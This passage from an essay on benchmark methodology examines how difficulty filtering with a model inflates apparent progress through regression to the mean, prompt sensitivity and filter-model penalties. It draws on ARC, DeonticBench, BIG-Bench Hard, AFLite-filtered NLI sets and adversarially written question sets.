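Humanity's Last Exam shows that a rerun is hard to interpret when several things have changed. Four screening models later scored 2.7 to 8.0 percent. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to randomness in the models' answers and to guessing on multiple-choice questions, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

Regression to the mean surely explains part of the rebound. The highest score went to o1, which runs only at temperature 1, while the other three models ran at temperature 0 in the final test. But o1 was also the strongest of the four, which could explain its higher score. Reviewers had also helped contributors revise questions after the screening, and the grader had changed from GPT-4o to o3-mini. Multiple-choice questions, about a quarter of the benchmark, could be included even if one model answered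 them correctly. So these scores don't cleanly measure the rebound.

An older benchmark, ARC, gives a clearer view, and its filter models weren't language models. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced ARC as a set of 7,787 school science questions, mostly with four options. Its Challenge Set contains the 2,590 questions that two simple programs both failed. One program, the retrieval solver, searched a large collection of web text for a sentence resembling the question plus one of the options. The other chose the option whose words occurred unusually often near the words of the question. "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" went into the Easy Set because many sentences mention barometers and pressure together.

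On the test portion of the Challenge Set, the retrieval solver scored 1.02 percent and the word-association solver 2.03 percent, while guessing would have scored 25.02 percent. Scores this far below chance on multiple-choice questions are a warning sign. Both solvers scored above zero only because Clark and colleagues gave partial credit for ties.

Running the same programs again on the same text would have produced the same scores. However, Clark and colleagues also ran the retrieval solver with a different collection of text, which comes closer to a fresh attempt:

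| Retrieval solver | Challenge Set | Easy Set | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text collection | 1.02% | 74.48% | 50.2% |
| New text collection | 20.26% | 62.55% | 48.6% |

The last column is calculated from the sizes of the two test portions. The solver became slightly worse overall, yet its Challenge score rose by 19 points while its Easy score fell by 12. Both changes are regression to the mean. The new Challenge score was still slightly below what guessing would get, and Clark and colleagues suggest that the two collections shared some text that pointed to the same wrong options.

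A change of this kind has to keep the test format the same, because format can affect scores even when no questions are filtered out. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) reports that Llama 70B's accuracy on SIQA, a test of social common sense, rose by 24 percent when the model received all the answer options together instead of one at a time.

### What an equally able new model would score

So far the same model has taken the test twice, but readers usually care more about the next model to come out, and here the rebound can look like progress. In 2026, *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, by Shashwat Goel (writing as shash42), considered a builder who runs a frontier model on some questions, keeps the 30 percent it gets wrong and launches the benchmark at 0 percent. If the questions are independent draws and models make unrelated errors, a new model that is no better should score 70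 percent, because the old model's failures don't predict the new one's.

Goel says plainly that the assumptions don't hold. How much this matters depends on how far the two models succeed on the same questions. If q_i is the new model's solve rate on question i, its expected score after one failure by the filter model is:

mean of q_i − covariance of p_i and q_i ÷ (1 − mean of p_i)

The covariance is the mean of p_i × q_i minus the product of the two means. If the models' strengths are unrelated, it is zero and the new model scores Goel's 70 percent. If the new model has the same solve rates as the filter model, the covariance in the invented pool is 0.114. Dividing by 0.30 gives a drop of 38.1 points, so the new model scores 31.9 percent, the same as the filter model on its fresh run.

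Every model fails the broken questions, so the covariance cannot reach zero. Even if the two models' errors were unrelated on the sound questions, the new model would score 61.4 percent on this pool. Models with partly related errors would normally score between 31.9 and 61.4 percent.

Several studies suggest that real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models that shared a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as capability rises, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Question difficulty explained little of this increase, since similarity was only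 slightly higher on harder questions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. These correlations are for forecasts rather than exam answers, so they don't apply directly to a benchmark.

The overlap also varies a lot between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ran models five times each on GPQA Diamond and matched every run of one model with every run of the other, giving 25 pairings per question. Among pairings in which at least one model was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 percent across the four pairs of models it illustrates. A difficulty filter needs a looser measure, because any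 wrong answer counts as a failure, but the spread is too wide for builders to assume a standard figure.

If the pattern within developers holds, the score of a new model from the filter model's family should rebound less than that of an equally able model from another developer. The other developer's model would then seem to have made more progress only because it made different mistakes from the filter model.

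Scores can also rise faster than ability because a hard subset magnifies real gains. Suppose a new model matches the filter model except on the 100 questions that the filter model solves 5 percent of the time, which the new model solves 50 percent of the time. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 74.5 percent, up from the filter model's 70. On the subset of questions that the filter model failed four times, it scores 33.0 percent, an apparent gain of 33 points over the filter model's published score of 0. Of these points, 8.1 are the rebound, which the filter model would also get if it were retested. The other 24.9 are real improvement, but they exceed the 4.5-point gain on the whole pool because the filter removed most of the questions on which the two models perform equally.

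Magnifying real gains is a legitimate reason to build a hard subset, but producing a rebound is not. The simplest way to remove the rebound is to compare new models with the filter model's fresh score. Goel worries that if every benchmark launches this way, people will learn that large improvements don't match their own experience and stop taking them seriously. Goel advises working out what makes the remaining questions harder than the discarded ones, and whether that is the ability the benchmark should measure. I find no way to do this from the launch score alone.

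### Separating luck from difficulty with held-out attempts

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, measured the rebound directly by reanalysing 7,554 public runs from SkillsBench. This benchmark tests whether "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that a coding agent can load, help it complete tasks. They grouped the runs into 1,421 cells, each covering one agent setup on one task and containing at most three runs with skills and three without. In 169 cells, the agent did worse with skills. Other researchers had begun to use such results to decide which skills to drop.

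Picking out the cells with an apparent loss is much like picking out the questions that a model failed. To see how much of the loss was luck, Zhang and Long took the 1,202 cells with at least two runs per condition and set aside one random run from each condition. They selected cells using only the remaining runs, then checked the same cells on the runs they had set aside. They repeated this with 2,000 random splits and averaged the results:

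| Cells selected because | Cells per split | Effect of skills on the selecting runs | Effect on held-out runs | 95% interval for held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills appeared to hurt | about 123 | −56.2 points | −9.9 points | −16.8 to −2.7 |
| The agent scored at least 80% without skills | about 279 | −16.1 points | −0.5 points | −4.0 to +3.1 |

In the high-baseline cells, almost all of the loss disappeared. Many of those cells had qualified because the runs without skills happened to go well, which made the runs with skills look poor by comparison. In the cells selected for an apparent loss, most of the loss disappeared but some remained, so the selection had picked up more than noise. Zhang and Long caution against treating the ratio of −9.9 to −56.2 as the share of the harm that is real, because the group mixes cells with different effects and the data can't separate harm caused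 by skills from other interference between runs.

The same procedure works for a hard subset:

1. Run the filter model on the whole candidate pool at least k + 1 times, with random sampling on and the same prompt and grader throughout. Save the mark for every attempt.
2. For each question, set aside one attempt at random. Apply the filter's rule to k of the others.
3. Score the surviving questions twice, once on the selecting attempts and once on the attempts set aside.
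4. Repeat with many random splits and average both scores.
5. To get an interval, resample whole questions, or whole groups of related questions, and recalculate.

Repeating the splits reduces the noise from any one division, but every split reuses the same attempts, so 2,000 splits are not 2,000 independent experiments. If the discarded questions are no longer available, a tester can run the filter model again on the published subset. With 300 questions in the subset and a score near 32 percent, a single new run has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. More runs reduce the part of that margin that comes from inconsistent answers, but not the part that comes from having only 300 questions.

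Zhang and Long used a second check that needs no new runs. They tested a rule that turns skills off wherever the agent already scores at least 80 percent without them. On the recorded runs, the rule seemed to gain 2.9 points over always loading skills. When they shuffled the "with" and "without" labels inside each cell, which removes any real effect of skills, the rule seemed to gain even more, 4.5 points. On held-out runs, the gain was 0.1 points, with an interval that included zero.

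They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose an agent passes a task 70 percent of the time with or without skills. All three runs without skills will pass with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 percent. Whenever that happens, the rule switches skills off and records a perfect score, although the expected score is still 70 percent. Luck alone therefore adds about 10 points on average to the score for such a cell.

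A benchmark builder can adapt the shuffle by mixing the filter model's and an outside model's attempts at each question, assigning them at random to two invented names, and applying the filter to the first name's attempts. The two names have the same expected ability, so any gap between their scores on the filtered subset comes from the selection.

Prompt tuning creates the opposite bias. A developer who tries many prompts on the same questions and reports the best score will usually overstate how well that prompt works, which statisticians call the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) also uses repeated splits to correct for this, but it splits the questions, using some to set each prompt's weight and the others to calculate the score. Splitting the questions suits prompt tuning because a prompt has to work on new questions. A hard subset is a fixed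 list of questions, so its builder has to split the attempts at each question instead.

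## Checking whether the questions are hard only without examples

Repeating the filter model's attempts with the same prompt shows how much of its low score was bad luck. Changing the prompt shows whether the low score depends on how the tester asked. In zero-shot testing, a difficulty filter records a failure whether the model couldn't do the reasoning, found the right answer but printed it in a form the grader can't read, or followed a reasonable convention that differs from the one behind the gold answer.

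A strict filter also concentrates such failures. Take an invented pool of 1,000 questions and a filter that keeps a question only if the model fails it four times in zero-shot testing:

| Kind of question | In the pool | Zero-shot solve rate | Few-shot solve rate | Survive the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 95% | 95% | under 0.01 |
| Missing an instruction that an example supplies | 200 | 5% | 90% | 162.9 |
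| Hard | 100 | 5% | 5% | 81.5 |

Examples raise the model's accuracy from 68 to 85 percent on the whole pool and from 5 to 62 percent on the questions that survive the filter. The model usually gets two thirds of the surviving questions right after seeing an example, so the subset is easier than the 5 percent score suggests. If the builder had run the same filter with few-shot prompts, almost only the 100 hard questions could have survived, and examples would have made no difference.

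### What to rerun

The check is to test the model on the survivors again, changing one thing at a time:

1. **Add worked examples.** Put one or two solved questions from outside the subset in the prompt. If the score jumps, the model was missing something an example can convey, such as the output format, a convention or a rule it tends to skip.
2. **Ask for the answer alone.** If the filter required a program or some other structured output, drop that requirement. A jump here means that producing the structure was the obstacle.
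3. **Allow more attempts.** With a solve rate of 5 percent, a model gets at least one of twenty attempts right 64 percent of the time. This works only for open answers, because on a yes-or-no question guessing soon produces a success.
4. **Provide tools,** such as a search command or a way to run code.

The tester should make the same changes on a random sample of the whole pool. In the invented case, adding examples would raise the score by 17 points on that sample and by 57 on the questions that survived the filter. A score that stays low is weaker evidence than one that rises, because the examples may have been badly chosen.

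### How DeonticBench selected its hard tasks

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) tested every model with three kinds of prompt, so its results already contain the first two reruns. The benchmark has 6,232 tasks in which a model must apply written rules to a case. Two sets cover US federal tax. In SARA Numeric the model calculates the tax owed, and in SARA Binary it decides whether a claim follows from the law. The other sets cover airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals.

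In "direct" testing, the model just answers the question. In zero-shot testing, it must write a program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. In few-shot testing, the model must write the same program, but Dou and colleagues add one or two example programs to the prompt.

They built the hard subsets in five steps:

1. OpenAI's o3 wrote reference programs for a small batch of tasks in each domain. Experts checked a random selection for missing rules, altered facts and leaked answers.
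2. Programs that passed this review became worked examples, and o3 wrote the remaining programs with those examples in its prompt.
3. A program counted only if it ran without warnings and printed the gold answer. If it failed, o3 tried again with its earlier code and the error output in view. If the second attempt also failed, the researchers discarded the task.
4. o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each attempted every task twice by writing Prolog. One failure in the six attempts made a task "potentially hard".
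5. People reviewed those tasks and removed noisy or ambiguous ones. Part of what remained became the hard subset, and the rest went back into the training data.

So o3 both approved tasks and helped pick the ones that models fail. The approval stage apparently removed none of the baggage tasks, since DeonticBench has 300 and so does *RuleArena*, the earlier benchmark they come from. The housing set shrank from 6,853 questions to 5,314, but Dou and colleagues don't say how much of that loss came from the approval stage.

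They also don't state which prompt the models received in step 4. Their description, "with Prolog generation", fits zero-shot and few-shot prompts equally well. The difference matters because a filter lowers scores most in the setting where it ran.

### The baggage scores

The Airline hard subset has 80 tasks. Each score is the percentage correct, based on three attempts per task:

| Model | Part in the filter | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Direct |
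|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | yes | 18.5 | 90.8 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | yes | 2.5 | 77.9 | 29.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 5.7 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | no, but same family as GPT-5.2 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 1.7 | 41.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 | no | 0.0 | 42.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 0.6 | 28.4 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | no | 4.6 | 22.9 | 12.8 |

With one or two examples, o3 gets nine in ten questions right on these tasks, though the zero-shot scores alone would suggest that the tasks are beyond nearly every model.

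The filter is unlikely to have caused the gap. Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash took no part in it and still scored below 2 percent zero-shot. The rule was also lenient. If the filter ran zero-shot, and the three filtering models' solve rates across the pool were similar to those in the table, at least one of the six attempts at nearly every baggage task would have failed, so the filter would have removed almost nothing. If it ran few-shot, it would have lowered the few-shot scores, and the gap on the full set could be even wider.

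Examples raised the filter models' scores by 72 to 80 points but the other five models' scores by only 12 to 43, and this gap is harder to explain. A zero-shot filter penalty would produce it, but so would greater ability, if stronger models make better use of an example. The examples also came from programs written by o3, so they may have suited that model. Dou and colleagues report scores only on the hard subsets, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

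The prompt even changes the ranking. GPT-5.1 beats GPT-5.2 by 38 points zero-shot and loses to it by 26 few-shot.

### What an example adds

The zero-shot prompt for baggage contained only the policy, the case, the question and a request for a runnable program whose final lines print the total. It gave no guidance on how to read the policy, and one of the benchmark's sample tasks shows why that could hurt performance.

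Linda flies business class from Charlotte to Phoenix on a $186 ticket and checks four bags. Two bags are free, and the other two cost $150 and $200. Three of the bags each incur a $200 surcharge for size or weight, whether or not they are free. The fourth weighs 54 pounds and is slightly too big. Its surcharge is $100 if it is a paid bag but only $30 if it is a free one, because free bags may weigh more. The gold answer, $1,166, is based on Linda checking this bag free. A model that treats the first two bags on the list as free gets $1,236 and fails, even if its arithmetic is right.

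Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, measured how common this is. They had Claude Opus 4.7 translate the baggage policy into a logic program once. For each case, a language model extracted only the facts, and a solver worked out the fee. On 94 of the 300 tasks, the solver found two or three answers that fitted the policy, until the researchers added an instruction to choose the cheapest. A worked example can show this convention, which someone writing a program from the policy alone has to guess.

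The convention doesn't explain everything, since the other 206 tasks had only one possible answer. (The 80 hard tasks may contain more than their share of the 94, but nobody has published that count.) Another cause is that models skip rules they have been given. In testing the original 300 tasks, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *RuleArena*, found that models often added the oversize fee to the overweight fee, although the policy says to charge only the higher one. They tested models with and without one worked example, asking for reasoning in plain language and not for Prolog. The averages below follow from their results at three levels of difficulty:

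| Model | Correct, no example | Correct, one example | Needed rules applied, no example | Needed rules applied, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 17.7% | 58% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 59% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.7% | 23.3% | 67% | 80% |
| o1-preview | 37.3% | 54.7% | 87% | 91% |

Nobody had filtered the tasks for difficulty, so the effect of examples predates DeonticBench, although these are old models. The example mainly helped models identify which rules to use. For GPT-4o, the share of needed rules it applied rose by 26 points, while the share it applied correctly rose by only 3.

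A low zero-shot score means different things depending on which of the two causes produced it. Failing to guess an unstated convention is weak evidence about a model's reasoning. Overlooking a written rule is a real weakness, and anyone who plans to give a model a policy without examples should take it into account. Neither cause means the tasks are beyond current models. In Nair and colleagues' system, three models reached 94 to 100 percent on all 300 tasks, and an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 1 percent on its own reached 61 percent.

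Examples don't help every model either. On the same 300 tasks, Nair and colleagues found that one example barely changed GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy, which was 37 percent with the example and 38 percent without it. When they reworded the cases without changing the meaning, accuracy fell to 17 percent with the example and 27 percent without it.

### When examples lower the score

SARA Numeric, the tax calculation set, reverses the baggage result for several models. Its hard subset has 35 tasks, with four attempts at each:

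| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 44.4 | 15.2 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.6 | 17.1 | 20.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 23.7 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.7 | 0.7 | 32.1 |

If the filter used few-shot prompts, it would have selected tasks that o3 fails when given examples, and the filter would account for part of o3's 29-point drop. The examples may also have misled the models. A worked tax program uses particular sections of the law, and a model that copies its structure may leave out a section that the new case needs. No published evidence distinguishes between these explanations.

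Still, o3 can do better than 15.2 percent with examples. Each of these tasks entered the benchmark only after a reference program printed its gold answer, and o3 wrote most of those programs with examples in its prompt. Unlike in the test, it could try again after seeing what went wrong, and people corrected some of the programs.

Most of these differences are uncertain because there are so few tasks. One task is worth 2.9 points on SARA Numeric and 3.6 points on the 28-task immigration subset. On the tax tasks, o3's 95 percent intervals are 29 to 60 percent zero-shot and 3 to 28 percent few-shot, which don't quite overlap. GPT-5.2's intervals overlap widely (14 to 43 percent and 6 to 28 percent), so its apparent drop could be noise. On the baggage tasks, the gap is far larger than the uncertainty. o3's intervals there are 10 to 28 percent zero-shot and 84 to 96 percent few-shot.

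These intervals can mislead in two ways. Dou and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly resampling the tasks and drawing one of the model's attempts at each. This measures the uncertainty of a single run, so it overstates the uncertainty of an average over three or four. And for Kimi K2's zero-shot baggage score of 0.0, the interval runs from 0 to 0, because resampling only failures always produces failures. With no successes on 80 tasks, the true rate could still be almost 4 percent. A better way to compare two prompts is to resample the differences between their scores on each task, since both are tested on the same tasks.

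### Dropping the program

The filter models had to write Prolog, so comparing those scores with scores for direct answers shows how much of the difficulty came from programming. SARA Binary has 30 tasks with two possible answers each, and guessing gets roughly 50 on the score Dou and colleagues use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.7 with few-shot Prolog, 43.9 with zero-shot Prolog and 70.0 when answering directly. Qwen3-235B, which had no part in the filtering, scored 27.2 with zero-shot Prolog and 66.5 when answering directly. A program that crashes counts as a wrong answer, which helps explain how models can do worse than guessing. The low Prolog scores on this subset are therefore not good evidence that models can't follow tax law.

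The direct-answer format can also fail. On the immigration appeals, Claude scored 63 with either kind of program but 7.2 when answering directly. Poor reasoning alone is unlikely to produce a score that low on a two-way choice, so the grader probably couldn't parse many of its answers.

On the housing questions, every model scored lower when answering directly than when writing a program, whether few-shot or zero-shot. GPT-5.1 scored 46.8 with few-shot programs, 41.2 with zero-shot programs and 18.4 with direct answers. The 46.8 was the best score by any model in any setting, but it is still lower than guessing would score. Neither a lack of examples nor the requirement to write a program explains this, so the questions themselves need checking.

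### Adding tools

In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) reran four of the five hard subsets with tools in June 2026. The model could search a file of the rules with terminal commands and run Python, and it had ten minutes per task. In the stronger of the two main setups, GPT-5.2's score rose from 30 to 60 percent on SARA Numeric and from 2.5 to 36.3 percent on the baggage tasks.

Tools doubled GPT-5.2's score on the tax tasks, where examples had not helped, but on the baggage tasks they raised its score less than half as much as examples had in April. This makes sense if the tax tasks mostly require finding provisions and calculating, while the baggage tasks depend partly on a convention that can't be found by searching the policy.

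Tools lowered the scores of many weaker models. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, fell from 34 to 11 percent on SARA Numeric. Timeouts explain some of the decline, since they counted as failures and openly downloadable models ran out of time in a quarter of their trials with tools. But Qwen3.5-397B rose from 53 to 77 percent on SARA Numeric, the highest tax score in the comparison, even though it fell from 19 percent to zero on baggage. The paper's summary that openly downloadable models get worse with tools is therefore too broad.

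The June results also show the risk of comparing prompts across papers. GPT-5.1's direct score on the baggage subset was 28.4 percent in April and 86.3 percent in June, while GPT-5.2's fell from 29.9 to 2.5 percent. In June, the researchers turned off both models' extended reasoning, but *DAR* doesn't explain the discrepancy. Tools raised GPT-5.2's baggage score 34 points above its June direct score, but only 6 points above its April one. If the June figure for GPT-5.1 is right, that model could do most of the "hard" baggage tasks without examples, programs or tools. Anyone running this check should test every setting in one new experiment, with the same model version and grader.

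### BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench Hard (2022) is the best-known hard subset whose difficulty depends on the prompt. It was drawn from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. According to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023), the best models had already beaten the average human rater on 65 percent of those tasks. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), the builders of BIG-Bench Hard first dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores, or answers that a program could not mark as multiple choice or by exact match. They then dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater, which left 23 tasks.

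This filter worked on whole tasks rather than single questions. A task's average over a hundred or more examples depends much less on luck than one answer does, so regression to the mean can explain little of what followed.

Models had fallen short on these tasks "when asked directly", that is, when they had to answer at once. Researchers then used chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. With this method, according to *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024), Google's PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so on 17. PaLM was one of the models that had failed to do so when asked directly, so the prompt had been the obstacle on those 10 tasks. The gains may not have come from learning good reasoning from the examples, since *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* found that examples with faulty logic helped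 about as much as sound ones.

Better models closed the rest of the gap, and the top scores had passed 90 percent by 2025. Kazemi and colleagues point out that some tasks also had shortcuts, such as one about recognising shapes from drawing commands, where the answer was "triangle" whenever there were three line commands. Most problems took only a few steps of reasoning, because their writers had designed them for the models of the time. Even so, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the set as tasks that "remain difficult for large language models", which was true in 2022 for models that had to answer immediately.

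## Comparing the filter model with models that took no part

A tester can repeat attempts and vary the prompt to find out how much of the filter model's low score comes from bad luck or the choice of prompt. Any remaining drop may occur because the surviving questions are hard for every model, or because they are hard mainly for the filter model, since the filter selected questions that match its particular weaknesses. The tester has to run other models on the same questions to distinguish these two explanations.

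### Calculating the filter penalty

The calculation uses the filter model's and an outside model's scores on both the full pool and the hard subset. The filter model's score on the subset has to come from a fresh run.

filter penalty = (filter model's drop from pool to subset) − (outside model's drop from pool to subset)

Go back to the invented pool in which one failure was enough to keep a question, leaving 300 of the 1,000. Suppose an outside model also scores 70 percent on the pool, and 45 percent on the 300:

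| | Full pool | Hard subset | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model, fresh run | 70% | 31.9% | 38.1 points |
| Outside model | 70% | 45% | 25 points |

Shared difficulty accounts for 25 points of the filter model's drop, and the filter penalty accounts for the other 13.1. A tester who used the selecting run would have recorded 0 percent for the filter model and calculated a penalty of 45 points, of which 31.9 are due to regression to the mean.

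The size of the penalty depends on how similar the two models are. With p_i again for the filter model's solve rate on question i, and q_i for the outside model's, the expected penalty after one failure is:

(variance of p_i − covariance of p_i and q_i) ÷ (1 − mean of p_i)

If the two sets of solve rates are equally spread out, the penalty equals the filter model's drop multiplied by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between them. In the example, r is 0.66. A model from the filter model's own family might have a correlation of 0.9, in which case its score would fall by 34.3 points and the penalty would appear to be only 3.8. Models from that family therefore don't count as outside models. Unrelated models also differ in how closely they resemble the filter model, so it is better to test several and report the range.

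Shared difficulty is not all real difficulty either, because the 50 broken questions alone would cost the outside model 8.6 points.

With 300 questions, the gap between 31.9 and 45 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points if the two scores vary independently. Both models answered the same questions, so a tester can get a better interval by resampling the questions and recalculating all four scores each time.

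### Why the models need similar ability

A weak model's score has little room to fall. Suppose an outside model scores 20 percent on the pool and 8 percent on the subset, a drop of 12 points. The formula then gives a penalty of 26.1 points. But the weak model lost 60 percent of its score and the filter model lost only 54 percent, so it is hard to argue that filtering hurt the filter model more. This is a floor effect, in which scores can't fall below a certain level, and it hides how hard the questions are for weak models. On a multiple-choice test, the floor is usually the score from guessing. A model that scores 35 percent on four-option questions can drop only about 10 points before it reaches the 25 percent expected from guessing.

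Strong models cause the opposite problem. An outside model that solves everything except the 50 broken questions scores 95 percent on the pool and 83.3 percent on the subset, a drop of 11.7 points. The formula gives a penalty of 26.4 points, although the outside model is simply better. Comparing the percentage of its score that each model loses doesn't help, because the outside model loses only 12 percent.

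The outside models should score within a few points of the filter model on the full pool. If no such model exists, the tester can use one slightly weaker model and one slightly stronger one, and check whether both comparisons show a penalty of similar size. None of this is possible if the builder published only the hard subset and kept no record of the discarded questions.

### Filtering four datasets with 18 models

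Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. The models included several versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are smaller language models that need extra training, called fine-tuning, before they can do a given task. The researchers used each model in turn as the filter model, then ran all 18 on every filtered test.

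The tests came from four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to judge whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

The filter was an adapted version of AFLite, an existing algorithm that removes questions simple classifiers can answer. It works like this:

1. Fine-tune the filter model on a small part of the training data (10 percent for MNLI and SNLI, 5,000 examples for the other two). Use it to turn every question into a list of numbers that represents its content.
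2. Split the remaining training examples at random 64 times. For each split, train a simple classifier on part of the examples, using only those lists of numbers.
3. Have all 64 classifiers answer every test question, and record the share that get it right.
4. Remove every test question that at least 75 percent of the classifiers answered correctly.
5. Remove the most predictable training examples too, up to 10,000 for MNLI and SNLI and up to 500 for the others. Then start again from step 2 with what is left.
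6. Stop when a round finds fewer predictable training examples than that limit, or when the training set has shrunk to a chosen size.

The filter model influences the filtering through the lists of numbers, which make some questions easy for the classifiers and leave others hard. It never answers a question itself. In most cases, the first round alone removed more than half of the test questions.

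For the tests, Phang and colleagues fine-tuned new copies of all 18 models on the full training data, three times each from different random starts. They also repeated the filtering three times and averaged the results. They never tested the same copy they had used for filtering, so random variation in a single copy can't explain much of what they found.

Filtering made MNLI much harder for all the models. Most scored between 80 and 90 percent on the unfiltered questions, but none scored above 45 percent when the strongest DeBERTa model did the filtering (guessing gets about 33 percent). Stronger filter models generally produced subsets that were harder for every model. The drops were smaller on the two common-sense tests, perhaps because those tests were harder to begin with and the classifiers found fewer easy questions to remove.

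The ranking of the models also changed with the filter model, even after excluding each model's result on its own subset. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filter models scrambled the order. On the common-sense tests, better models still tended to rank higher. Phang and colleagues offer two explanations. The filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or the remaining questions may be so hard that every model is close to guessing and small differences decide the order. The second would be enough to explain MNLI, where a strong filter left scores between about 35 and 45 percent. Eighteen models spread over ten points are only 0.6 points apart on average. But if the second explanation is right, so is the first, because a test that leaves every model near chance can't rank them.

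When models took a test filtered with their own base model, nearly all of them fell in the rankings, most by several places, and none rose. The only ones that didn't fall were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. Noise is a poor explanation for this pattern, because random reshuffling would have moved some of the middle-ranked models up.

Rank is a poor measure of the size of the penalty. If adjacent models are 0.6 points apart, a fall of five places may mean a loss of only 3 points, which is small compared with a drop of 40 or more points shared by the models.

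Phang and colleagues advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to measure a dataset's difficulty with the model that filtered it. They also suggest filtering with several different models, so that the penalty does not fall entirely on one model. That would take more computation, and it would not fix another problem they found with the answers themselves.

### Survivors on which people disagree

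Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI question, and a question had entered the dataset only if at least three of them agreed. Phang and colleagues used these labels to check what kind of question AFLite keeps. The table gives the average agreement for some of the filter models, from weakest to strongest:

| Filter model | MNLI, removed in first round | MNLI, survivors | SNLI, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
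| None (all questions) | – | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Smallest MiniBERTa | 90.4% | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT-Base | 91.0% | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 90.8% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa v3 Large | 90.6% | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Agreement can't go below 60 percent, because at least three of the five labels always match. The fall from 88.5 to 73.2 percent is therefore more than half of the largest fall possible. Agreement on the questions removed in the first round was about 91 percent whichever model did the filtering.

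A stronger filter model solves more of the clear questions, so disputed questions make up a larger share of those that remain. The number of remaining questions doesn't explain the pattern, since it didn't shrink steadily on these two datasets as the filter models got stronger.

We can't tell from the labels why people disagreed. A question may be difficult enough that careless annotators get it wrong, it may have two defensible answers, or its gold answer may be wrong. Phang and colleagues don't decide between these explanations, but argue that marking such questions against a single majority answer is inadequate. They suggest collecting more labels for the disputed questions and testing whether models can predict how people's answers divide.

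Disputed questions lower every model's score, so they count as shared difficulty and not as part of the filter penalty. A low penalty is therefore not evidence that the questions are sound.

### Questions written to defeat one model

Some benchmark builders go further than filtering and have people try to write questions that a model gets wrong, checking its answers as they go. ANLI, a test with the same three possible answers as MNLI, was built this way in three rounds. The writers tried to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the other two. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MNLI and SNLI and tested them on questions from all three rounds.

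In the first round, about half of the models scored at chance and the stronger ones did better. In rounds 2 and 3, most models scored at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models were clearly above it. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance in both of those rounds.

A model guessing at random would get about a third of the answers right. A model scores well below that only if it tends to pick wrong answers, as the model the writers had been trying to fool did in these rounds. This result is useful because most models scored at chance, a floor effect that meant a penalty could only show up as a score below chance. The RoBERTa-Large tested was a new copy, trained on less data than the one the writers faced, so the weakness wasn't limited to one copy.

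In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment that separates the weaknesses of a single copy from those of a type of model. They trained three models on SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a given passage. The models were BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, from weakest to strongest. Paid workers wrote questions about passages, and a question counted only if the model's answer overlapped too little with the worker's. This produced 12,000 questions against each model.

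On these questions, each original model gave exactly the right phrase 0 percent of the time. Running it again would have changed nothing, because these models give the same answer every time. Bartolo and colleagues instead retrained each model ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples:

| Model | Original copy on questions written against it | Retrained copies, average |
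|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0.0% | 11.6% |
| BERT-Large | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.0% | 16.1% |

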